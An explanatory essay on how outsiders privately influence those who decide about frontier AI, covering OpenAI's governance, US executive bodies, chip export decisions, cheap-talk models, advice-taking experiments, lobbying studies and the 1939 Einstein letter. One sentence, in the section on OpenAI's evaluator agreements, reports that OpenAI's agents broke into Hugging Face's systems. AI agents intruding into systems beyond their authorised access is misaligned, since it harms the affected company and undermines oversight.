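# Private persuasion and trusted advice as ways to influence those who control frontier AI

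## Who controls frontier AI and how outsiders reach them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that train them, or developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their executives decide what to train, when to release it and which safety rules to follow. Governments decide which foreign customers may buy advanced chips and how much officials can test a system before its public release.

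Most people who care about these decisions have no part in making them. Some campaign in public, while others talk privately to whoever decides or to someone that person trusts. Safety researchers, chip sellers, investors and rival executives all use this private approach. The practice is much older than AI. Physicists used it in 1939 to warn Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

### The people who decide

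OpenAI sets out its chain of command in its *Preparedness Framework*. This is a scaling policy, a published rule that ties further training or release to safety measures once a system reaches stated capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes every final decision, including whether to deploy a system and how much remaining risk to accept. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions.

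OpenAI's arrangement may not last. In August 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, still includes the advisory group and the board's safety committee, but it loosely states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Other developers divide the power differently. All these companies employ few people compared with the number their decisions affect. Wehner (2025), in *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies*, counted about 6,600 positions at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI together. Under rules like OpenAI's, nearly everyone in those positions can only advise on a release.

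The US government has limited say over the release of frontier models. At the start of June 2026, President Donald Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Developers may decline, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

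The federal testing centre, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. It has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

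In October 2026 Trump put four officials in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", named with his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

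The force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) also reports, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the meeting took up no new laws or rules. When Trump announced the force, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton's role would carry. This hardly reduces the force's appeal to an outsider, because its leaders can reach the president regardless of what they can order a developer to do.

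Chip exports are different because the government can block them. The Commerce Department licenses sales of advanced chips to China, and the president can overrule the department on policy. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Congress could override that decision by statute, and members of both parties were trying to do so a year later.

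Other governments also have some control over frontier AI. Britain runs its own testing institute. The European Union asks developers to follow risk-management steps under its AI Act, and Wehner points out that the Netherlands matters because it is home to ASML, a supplier the chip industry depends on. American states can go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control.

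### What counts as private persuasion

Private persuasion is an attempt to change a decision by speaking or writing, out of public view, to the decision-maker or the people around them. The decision-maker is the person or body with the authority to make the decision. A trusted adviser is someone whose judgment the decision-maker seeks or relies on, whether or not the adviser holds a formal position.

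Formal authority is a legal or contractual right to take, block or reverse a decision. OpenAI's board has formal authority over a release, but the Safety Advisory Group must convince someone who has it. Access is the ability to get a decision-maker's attention directly, by meeting, call or memo. Someone may see a president every week without influencing any decisions, but people often mistake access for influence, probably because access is much easier to observe.

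The insider approach means working quietly with officials or company leaders on terms they can accept. The outsider approach means putting pressure on them through the press, the public or open campaigns. Many people do both. David Sacks, Trump's first AI "czar", now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, which gives him a private channel to the president. He has also used social media to tell the heads of AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down (quoted in KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

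Paid lobbyists persuade on a client's behalf for a fee, and US federal law requires many of them to register and report their income. Lobbying is harder to distinguish from private persuasion when a company's chief executive does it himself. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before the H200 decision and, according to Lau and colleagues, had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. His effort was both commercial lobbying in the ordinary sense and private persuasion by someone the president knew well. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Nvidia sought to hire Democratic lobbyists.

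A bribe offers something of value in exchange for a decision, rather than an argument for it. Gifts that come without an explicit request are harder to classify. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an openly hostile article, lists large donations from technology companies toward a White House ballroom and a gold statue that Apple's former chief executive Tim Cook gave Trump. It doesn't link any of these gifts to a particular decision. Such gifts may win goodwill or access, or they may have no effect.

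Private persuasion is also hard to separate from pressure. When a president calls a company that needs export licences from his government, its directors have reasons to listen that have little to do with the quality of his argument.

### The channels

These are the main ways in, with an example of each.

- A call or meeting. In November 2026 Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to give Huang his job back after he had resigned.
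- A private memo. Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt in 1939 about uranium and the possibility of a new kind of bomb.
- An advisory post. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are external participants in the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the science council that Sacks co-chairs, so he will have a hand in what its leaders read without having a vote on what they do.
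- A funder's relationship. Wehner gives the case of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose early money let it nominate a member of OpenAI's board. Here the relationship turned into formal authority, since a director votes.
- Technical work the developer needs. Four evaluators (organisations that test AI systems for dangerous capabilities or behaviour) signed agreements in November 2026 to work with OpenAI's internal systems.
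- A convened meeting. On 3 December 2026 members of the task force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the outcome: the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by a board committee by the end of January.
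- A person close to the decision-maker. Einstein did not hand over his own letter. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took it to him.

Access through technical work comes with conditions. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The Associated Press points out that the large developers can limit evaluators' access or do without their evaluations.

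Wehner's list is wider than this one because it covers every direct way to affect an AI company. His fifteen levers fall into four groups. The direct work levers are joining the company, building something for it and collaborating with it. The governance levers are regulating it, suing it and setting standards for it. The levers on the company's own decisions are convincing its people, spreading ideas among them and setting social expectations. The economic levers are investing in it, selling to it, buying from it, shaping its market, changing its supply of talent and insuring it.

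Of the methods on Wehner's list, only "convince them" is private persuasion in the strict sense. Several others are ways of getting close enough to try, and some need no conversation at all. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival. A competitor could therefore affect OpenAI's safeguards just by releasing such a system. Wehner admits that he thought about the list for a day and did not try to measure which methods work.

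*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, distinguishes between the levers an actor holds over AI and the pathways by which others can influence that actor. Such lists tend to mix the two. An export licence, for example, is a lever held by the Commerce Department, and Huang's relationship with Trump was a pathway. Private persuasion always works through pathways, so it can achieve no more than the levers of the actor it influences allow.

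### Why influence is hard to prove

Ideally, one would measure an adviser's counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what was decided and what would have been decided without the adviser. If Trump would have approved the H200 sales anyway, Huang had no counterfactual influence on the approval, however many meetings he had. If Trump would otherwise have approved them six months later, Huang's influence was six months of sales. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the adviser.

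The evidence about what actually happened is also poor, because the talks are secret and sometimes the results are too. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whose suggestions it includes.

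Participants' own accounts are also unreliable. Advisers can impress donors and clients by claiming to have changed a president's mind, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Leaders may play down an adviser's influence because admitting that someone persuaded them can look weak. But they may also give someone credit in order to please an ally or to make a forced decision look like a kept promise.

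Other causes could also explain a company's decision. At least four could explain OpenAI's agreements with the four evaluators. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. OpenAI signed the White House accord at the end of September, and California filed its suit in the same week as the agreements.

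ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents OpenAI as admitting that political pressure forced it to act, but in the sentence it quotes, OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's pledge, and suspects a retreat because the access offered falls short of an employee's. The lawsuit looks like the weakest of the four explanations, because agreements this detailed presumably took more than a few days to negotiate, though OpenAI may have expected the lawsuit. Choosing among the other three would require documents that OpenAI hasn't released, and all three may well be partly right.

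### What to ask of each case

Certainty isn't possible for most of these episodes, but the same seven questions help distinguish strong claims of influence from weak ones.

1. Who decided?
2. Who advised?
3. How did the adviser get access?
4. What did the adviser ask for?
5. What did the decision-maker decide?
6. What else could explain the decision?
7. How long did the result last?

Huang's return to Nvidia shows how private persuasion and trusted advice work. The board made the decision, and Trump had no vote on it. He and Vance were advisers only in a loose sense, and their offices gave them access. They asked for Huang's reinstatement, and the timing is good evidence that they influenced the board. Huang resigned on 12 November during a security scandal, the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, and by 23 November it had done so.

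The answer to the sixth question weakens the case somewhat. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang left, which might have changed the directors' minds even without a request from the White House. Still, influence is easier to establish here than usual, because the board had stated its intention before it reversed itself and the request became public within days.

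It is too early to answer the seventh question about Huang's job, but there is at least a partial answer for the H200 sales. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped as of that month, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

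## When advice changes a decision: models and experiments

Decision-makers seldom get advice from people who have nothing to gain. Chip sellers want exports and safety groups want caution, so a president or chief executive who can't check a claim has to guess how much the speaker is exaggerating. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model of this problem that economists still start from. An adviser who knows more than the decision-maker sends a message, and the decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because sending a message takes no effort and lying carries no penalty. In this model, an adviser with a stake in the decision can still convey useful information, but only roughly, and the information gets less precise as the stake grows.

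### Advice from an interested party

In an invented example, a chief executive has to decide how long to delay a release for further testing, from 0 to 100 days. She thinks every length is equally likely to be right. Her safety adviser has studied the system and knows the right length. He is more cautious than she is, and wants a delay five days longer than the one she would choose if she knew what he knows.

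The delay is on a scale from 0 to 1, where θ is the right delay and a is the delay she chooses. Her loss is (a − θ)², and his is (a − θ − b)², where b is his bias, here 0.05. Because the errors are squared, one large error is worse than several small ones with the same total. For a sales director who wants an early release, b would be negative. Huang's commercial interest in selling chips to China is also a bias.

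She can't take an exact figure from him at face value. If she always did what he said, he would say 45 days whenever the truth was 40. Once she learned to subtract five days, he would add ten, and exact figures would soon be useless to her. But he can credibly tell her which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in, because to exaggerate he would have to name a higher range, which may move her further than he wants.

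When she knows only the range, her best choice is its midpoint. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides on cheap talk, derives the ranges from the case where the truth is exactly on a boundary. The adviser must then be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If he preferred one, he would also prefer it when the truth was just inside the other message's range, and he would lie.

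Call three boundaries in a row x, y and z. The message "between x and y" gets him the action (x + y)/2, and "between y and z" gets him (y + z)/2. When the truth is y he wants y + b, so he is indifferent only if y + b is halfway between those two actions:

y + b = ½ × [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

z = 2y − x + 4b

This means that z − y is 4b larger than y − x, so each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

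The ranges must fit between 0 and 1, which limits how many there can be. If there are n ranges and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to nL + 2bn(n − 1), which must equal 1. L must be positive, so 2bn(n − 1) must be less than 1. With b = 0.05, that quantity is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. L is then 0.4/3, or about 0.133, the next range is 0.2 longer, and the boundaries fall at about 0.133 and 0.467.

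The adviser can tell her "under 13 days", "13 to 47 days" or "over 47 days", and she will choose about 7, 30 or 73 days respectively. When the truth is 13.3 days, he wants her to choose 18.3. The two nearest choices she might make, 6.7 and 30, are both 11.7 days away from that, so he has no reason to shade the report.

Two ranges fit only if 4b is less than 1, so once b reaches 0.25, or 25 days, no message can be informative and asking does not help her. The table gives the best case for several levels of bias. The typical error is the square root of her average squared error.

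| Bias | Most messages possible | Boundaries (days) | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 2, 9, 19, 33, 51, 74 | 5.7 days |
| 5 days | 3 | 13, 47 | 12.6 days |
| 10 days | 2 | 30 | 17.6 days |
| 20 days | 2 | 10 | 24.7 days |
| 25 days or more | 1 | none | 28.9 days |

Even a small bias, five days on a scale of 100, limits an expert with precise knowledge to three phrases. The ranges these phrases cover are also uneven. An adviser known to favour long delays conveys the most when he recommends a short one, because he has the least reason to make that up. By the same logic, a chip seller is most believable when he admits that a sale would be risky.

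Her disbelief also hurts the adviser. With these losses, as Wolitzky shows, both of them prefer the version with the most messages, and the adviser would be better off if he could bind himself to tell the truth. She could instead hand him the decision. He would then choose five days too many every time, a much smaller error than the 12.6 days she can expect after listening to him. Even with a bias of 25 days, when his advice is worthless to her, letting him decide leads to a smaller error than guessing (25 days against 28.9). The model rules out handing over the decision by assuming that she can't commit in advance to follow him. OpenAI's leadership is in a similar position, since it can decide without its Safety Advisory Group.

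The two of them may not reach the best case. If she expects his advice to be uninformative, she will ignore it, and then he has no reason to make it informative. This "babbling" outcome is always possible, even between people who want the same thing. The *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that the ranges exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

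Honest advice is easier to get when the right answer can take only a few widely spaced values. If the right delay can only be 0, 25, 50 or 75 days, an adviser who wants a delay five days longer than the right one will report it honestly, because claiming the next value up would overshoot his own preference by 20 days. Wolitzky's example uses the same four values but a bias of almost 19 days, which gives the adviser a reason to lie. When no delay is needed, claiming 25 days gets him closer to what he wants than telling the truth.

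### What the model leaves out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can't prove what he says. Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts this with an older family of models, in which advisers can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In those models, if a chief executive knows that her adviser has test results and he won't show them, she can assume that they don't support him. An adviser with fairly good results will therefore show them to avoid being taken for one with bad results, and then an adviser with middling results will do the same. In the simplest version, advisers end up revealing all their evidence. This works only when the listener knows that the evidence exists and can understand it, so it might apply to a measurement of what a system did last week but not to a forecast of what its successor will do in three years.

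Leaders also have more than one adviser. Wolitzky describes an extreme arrangement in which two advisers both know the truth, and the decision-maker threatens to respond to conflicting reports by doing something both would hate. Each adviser then tells the truth if the other does. He admits the assumption behind this isn't necessarily realistic. In policy, experts often disagree honestly, and advisers who want the same thing can agree on a story beforehand.

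An adviser with one fixed aim can still be useful if the decision has more than one part. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't mind which. The buyer learns nothing from being told to buy something, but can believe the seller about which good is better. That comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves both better off. Safety advisers may be in this position when they tell a company which of two precautions to pay for, even if the company assumes they will always ask for more. The result is fragile, because a seller with even a slight preference between the goods has a reason to lie about which is better.

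The model also assumes that the adviser knows the truth and that the listener knows the adviser's bias. Neither assumption holds well for frontier AI. Experts disagree about the risks, and a listener may not be able to tell whether a warning comes from evidence, ideology or a wish to slow down a competitor. If the listener overestimates the adviser's bias, they will disregard good advice.

Finally, the adviser and the chief executive talk only once in the model. A trusted adviser expects to give advice again and has a reputation to protect, which can keep him honest even when lying would serve his immediate interest. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how people form such reputations. Three of their studies measured how much weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. Participants formed opinions of advisers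 quickly and revised them unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

### How far people move toward advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. Most later experiments on this use the same procedure. A participant estimates some number, such as the distance between two cities, sees someone else's estimate, and may then revise. The weight of advice is how far the participant moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two:

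weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official puts the chance of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack next year at 20 percent. An adviser says 70 percent, and the official settles on 40. The weight of advice is (40 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 0.4. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it outright scores 1.

That official would be close to average. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39. They use a benchmark of 0.5 because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually reduces error. They also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true mean may be lower.

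Experimenters usually present the advice as another person's estimate, without advocating for it, and participants still hold on to their own numbers. This means the participants were not guarding against the kind of bias Crawford and Sobel describe. One explanation is that people know their own reasons for an estimate but can't see the adviser's. If so, an adviser who explains the reasoning should have more influence than one who only gives a conclusion.

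Bailey and colleagues report that participants gave advice an average weight of 32 percent when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested good advice. The accuracy of the advice had no separate effect. An adviser with credentials, deserved or not, is therefore likely to have more influence than an unknown adviser who is right. Most questions about frontier AI are uncertain, and people who knew nothing special about the adviser gave more weight to advice on uncertain or subjective questions (55 percent) than on questions with a definite answer (35 percent).

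A mean of 0.39 could come from everyone moving 39 percent of the way towards the advice, or from half the people ignoring it and the other half moving 78 percent. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference paper by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, examined this difference using more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but people and studies varied a great deal. In some studies, participants declined advice outright more often than they compromised. For someone who has one meeting with one president, the chance of a flat refusal may matter more than the average.

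How far advice is from a person's own view also affects how much they use it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice experiments for a conference poster. In one, people estimated distances between European capitals and discounted advice that was very close to their own figure or very far from it. For this reason, a person who warns a sceptical chief executive about human extinction probably starts at a disadvantage. But more distant advice can still change a view more, even when it is discounted more heavily. Moving 20 percent of the way across a gap of 50 points is a change of 10 points, while moving 40 percent of the way across a gap of 20 is a change of only 8.

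### Who gets a hearing

Participants in these studies see the advice whether or not they asked for it. Outside the laboratory, an adviser first needs access to the decision-maker, and American political scientists have long suspected that money helps. This is hard to test because interest groups give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them. Donors could therefore get more meetings even if their donations had no effect.

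Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All 191 belonged to the same party and had not yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, the group had lined up about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns.

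Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and picked one from each group at random. That office got an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors". The other two got the same email with "local constituents" instead. The donor email did not say that the visitors had given to that representative.

| Most senior person who met the group | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) |
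|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Using the word "donors" in the email barely changed the chance of getting a meeting of any kind, but it made a meeting with a powerful person about five times as likely. The numbers are small: eight of 64 offices (12.5 percent) granted such a meeting when the email used the word, compared with three of 127 (2.4 percent) when it didn't. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.006), though the gap for members of Congress alone is less certain (p = 0.07). Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that offices may have taken the word as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

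The meetings seem to have changed little. Nine legislators, the same share of each group, co-sponsored the bill during the study, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. Nine co-sponsors are too few to show that access was useless.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public-records requests to city governments in five American states and did not find any advantage for donors. Their result is compatible with the one from Congress, because answering a records request is a routine legal duty, while a chief of staff has limited time and can choose whom to meet. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, argues that legislators give their limited time disproportionately to people who bring either electoral support or useful information about policy, which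 means that someone with no money to offer can still compete on information.

Lobbyists' connections are also worth money. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, tracks the earnings of lobbyists who had worked on the staff of a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it also appeared when the analysis included only departures that nobody could have planned for.

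A lobbyist who once worked for a senator still knows tax law and Senate procedure after the senator retires, so clients must have been paying partly for the relationship. It is harder to tell why the relationship was valuable. The lobbyist may have had access to the senator, or may only have understood how the senator thought, which would also lose its value when the senator left. Fees also reflect what clients hope to gain, so clients would pay for a connection that never changed a vote as long as they believed it might.

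### Informing the people who decide

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of information on leaders' beliefs and, in turn, on government policy. They gained access to thousands of mayors by working with a national association of Brazilian municipalities.

Their first experiment, on beliefs, involved 764 local officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores, and could then buy the results of a real evaluation with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the results moved their guesses toward them, and moved further when the evaluation had a large sample. It made no difference whether the evaluation came from a rich or a poor country.

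About a quarter of the officials did not change their guesses, but Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials accepted only what they already believed or wanted to hear.

The second experiment tested whether mayors would act on research. Before a convention in Brasília in 2016, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. Several trials had found that such letters make people more likely to pay. Of those invited, 37.9 percent came. Some 15 to 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending reminders. In the control group, 32 percent were, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

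The 10-point figure is the effect of attending the talk. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, the effect of being invited was about 38 percent of that, or just under 4 points, which is about 33 extra municipalities out of 881. The smaller figure is more useful for an organisation planning a briefing campaign, since it can send invitations but can't make anyone come. Even this smaller effect is impressive for a single 45-minute talk, and the result is better evidence of counterfactual influence than almost anything in the history of AI policy.

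It is less clear what persuaded the mayors. Some may never have heard of the letters, or the session may have reminded them that unpaid taxes were a problem. One might expect a general reminder to spread other tax measures too, but the researchers found no effect on financial incentives for paying, another common policy. They accept that a recommendation from the same people might have worked just as well without any research behind it. The source probably mattered too, since the mayors trusted the association that invited them.

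### Help for allies

All of this research treats advice as an attempt to change what someone believes. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) starts from the fact that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This is hard to explain if lobbyists aim to change beliefs, because a lobbyist who wanted to change votes would do better to visit the undecided.

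Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators have more goals than time to pursue them. A senator may care about AI safety, farm prices and veterans' hospitals, but her staff can work properly on only a few things each week. If a lobbyist supplies research, draft text and news of how colleagues will vote, her staff can achieve more per hour on the lobbyist's issue, so she does more on it without changing her opinion. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because it is worth something only to a legislator who also puts in effort of her own. It is no use to an opponent, who rejects the goal. The "useful assistant" method, in which AI policy advocates make themselves helpful to officials, is a subsidy of this kind.

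The two accounts call for different evidence. Persuasion should appear as a changed position, such as a switched vote or a public reversal, while a subsidy should appear as more work by someone whose position stayed the same, such as an amendment that a sympathetic senator would otherwise have had no time to write. Looking only for changed positions would therefore miss the effect of a subsidy. Counting every bill that a friendly senator introduces would overstate the effect, since she might have introduced some of them anyway.

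Time spent with allies is nevertheless weak evidence for the subsidy account, because in Crawford and Sobel's model, persuaders have a reason to talk to allies too. An ally is someone for whom b is small, which makes advice more informative. A senator who shares an adviser's goals but hasn't decided which bill would achieve them can learn a great deal from him, and may change her vote as a result. Outsiders often can't tell whether a friendly meeting provided help or changed someone's mind, and many meetings probably do both.

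### From students and mayors to a president

Nobody has run an experiment like these on presidents or the heads of AI companies, and there are too few such people to run one. The research can suggest the likely direction of an effect on them, but not its size.

Most of the laboratory studies involve strangers who deal with each other once, and participants seldom choose whether to receive advice. Leaders choose their advisers and see them repeatedly, so a trusted adviser probably gets more weight than the 48 percent that people gave to a stranger with good credentials. High stakes may raise that weight further. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, found that contestants playing for a lot of money on a Norwegian television game show gave the advice they asked for more weight than their own first estimates. That could be because of the money, because they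 had asked for the advice, or because they were on television.

In Yaniv's *Receiving other people's advice*, by contrast, people who knew more about a question discounted advice on it more. An AI company's chief executive has thought about AI for years and employs many of the world's experts, so outsiders should expect to influence him less than they would influence a president with no technical background. But that president may know a lot about elections or bargaining with foreign leaders, and so be hard to influence on the politics of an AI decision.

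The participants in these studies also had little reason to want anything but the right number. A president can give advice a high weight, come to believe that a risk is real, and still do nothing because acting would annoy his supporters or help a rival country.

The direction of the findings on access probably carries over better than their size. A president's time is even scarcer than a representative's, and his staff have to turn away nearly everyone. Chief executives of AI companies don't need campaign donations, but they do need capital, chips and engineers, and the people who supply these probably have little trouble getting a meeting. But Kalla and Broockman's fivefold difference is specific to a mass email about a minor bill, which wouldn't normally get anyone a meeting with a head of state.

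Hjort and colleagues compare their mayors with heads of state, since voters elect them directly and they have wide legal power over local policy. The mayors are the closest match in authority, but their decision was very easy. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and face little opposition. Delaying a frontier model could lose a company its lead over competitors, and blocking chip exports costs the seller billions. Someone will also argue the other side at the next meeting, which nobody did in Brasília. A good briefing probably has its largest effect on decisions that require little sacrifice and face no organised opposition, such as adding a test or setting up a reporting channel.

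## Scientists who advised Roosevelt and Churchill on the atomic bomb, 1939–1945

In 1939 a few physicists asked Franklin Roosevelt for a contact in the government and help raising private money for uranium research. This was easy to grant, and Roosevelt acted within days of hearing the request. By 1945 physicists wanted leaders to consult the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb, or not to drop it on a Japanese city without warning. These later requests had almost no effect, even though one of the people making them, Niels Bohr, met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in person.

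### Einstein's name and Sachs's access

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, started the effort. In January 1939 he learned that German scientists had split the uranium atom. If each split released neutrons, and these split more atoms, the chain reaction might make a bomb possible. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected such neutrons at Columbia University. Szilard expected to find money for the next experiments easily.

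Szilard was wrong, as he recalled years later in the UC San Diego Library's *America 1938 through November 1940*. The Navy turned the physicists away twice that year. First Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate working on the same problem, explained the subject to a Navy committee. The only result was a phone call in which Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser, asked a colleague whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked Gunn for research money, and Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way of providing it.

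Szilard first wanted Albert Einstein's help to warn Belgium. He and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, feared that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo, and Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians. Einstein hadn't heard about chain reactions, but he saw the danger at once and agreed to write to a Belgian minister. Szilard then had doubts, because neither he nor Wigner knew how to deal with governments. A refugee economist, Gustav Stolper, sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told him not to bother with government departments and offered to deliver a letter from Einstein to Roosevelt in person.

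Szilard needed Einstein's name because few people outside physics knew his own. In October he asked managers at the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. They had been expecting Fermi. The research director said he wasn't sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money, and the company offered only to sell him the graphite. Szilard blamed his own obscurity, but the company might well have refused Fermi too, since the experiment had no clear commercial use.

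Einstein signed the letter to Roosevelt on 2 August 1939, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces it. He wrote that scientists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction soon, and that very powerful bombs were conceivable but "much less certain". He warned that one bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps without an official post, to keep government departments informed, secure uranium ore and raise money from private donors. He also noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines, but he did not ask the government to build a bomb.

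Szilard sent the letter to Sachs in mid-August. Sachs took almost two months to deliver it, and war broke out in Europe before he did. Szilard and his friends were about to look for another way to reach the White House when Sachs saw Roosevelt on 11 October. On 19 October Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had set up a committee on uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it.

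The committee met two days later. Szilard's group had planned to ask only for the government's endorsement, which they could show to private foundations. But money came up by accident, and the army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow. Adamson lectured them on how morale, rather than weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied politely that in that case the army's budget could perhaps be cut, and Adamson told them they could have their $2,000.

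The committee eventually promised $6,000, but the money was slow to arrive. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the project, dates the first report of the transfer to 20 February 1940. Szilard had told Briggs in October that a full-scale test might need 100 metric tons of graphite (*The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, 1939). He later claimed that nobody in the United States ran any experiments toward a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

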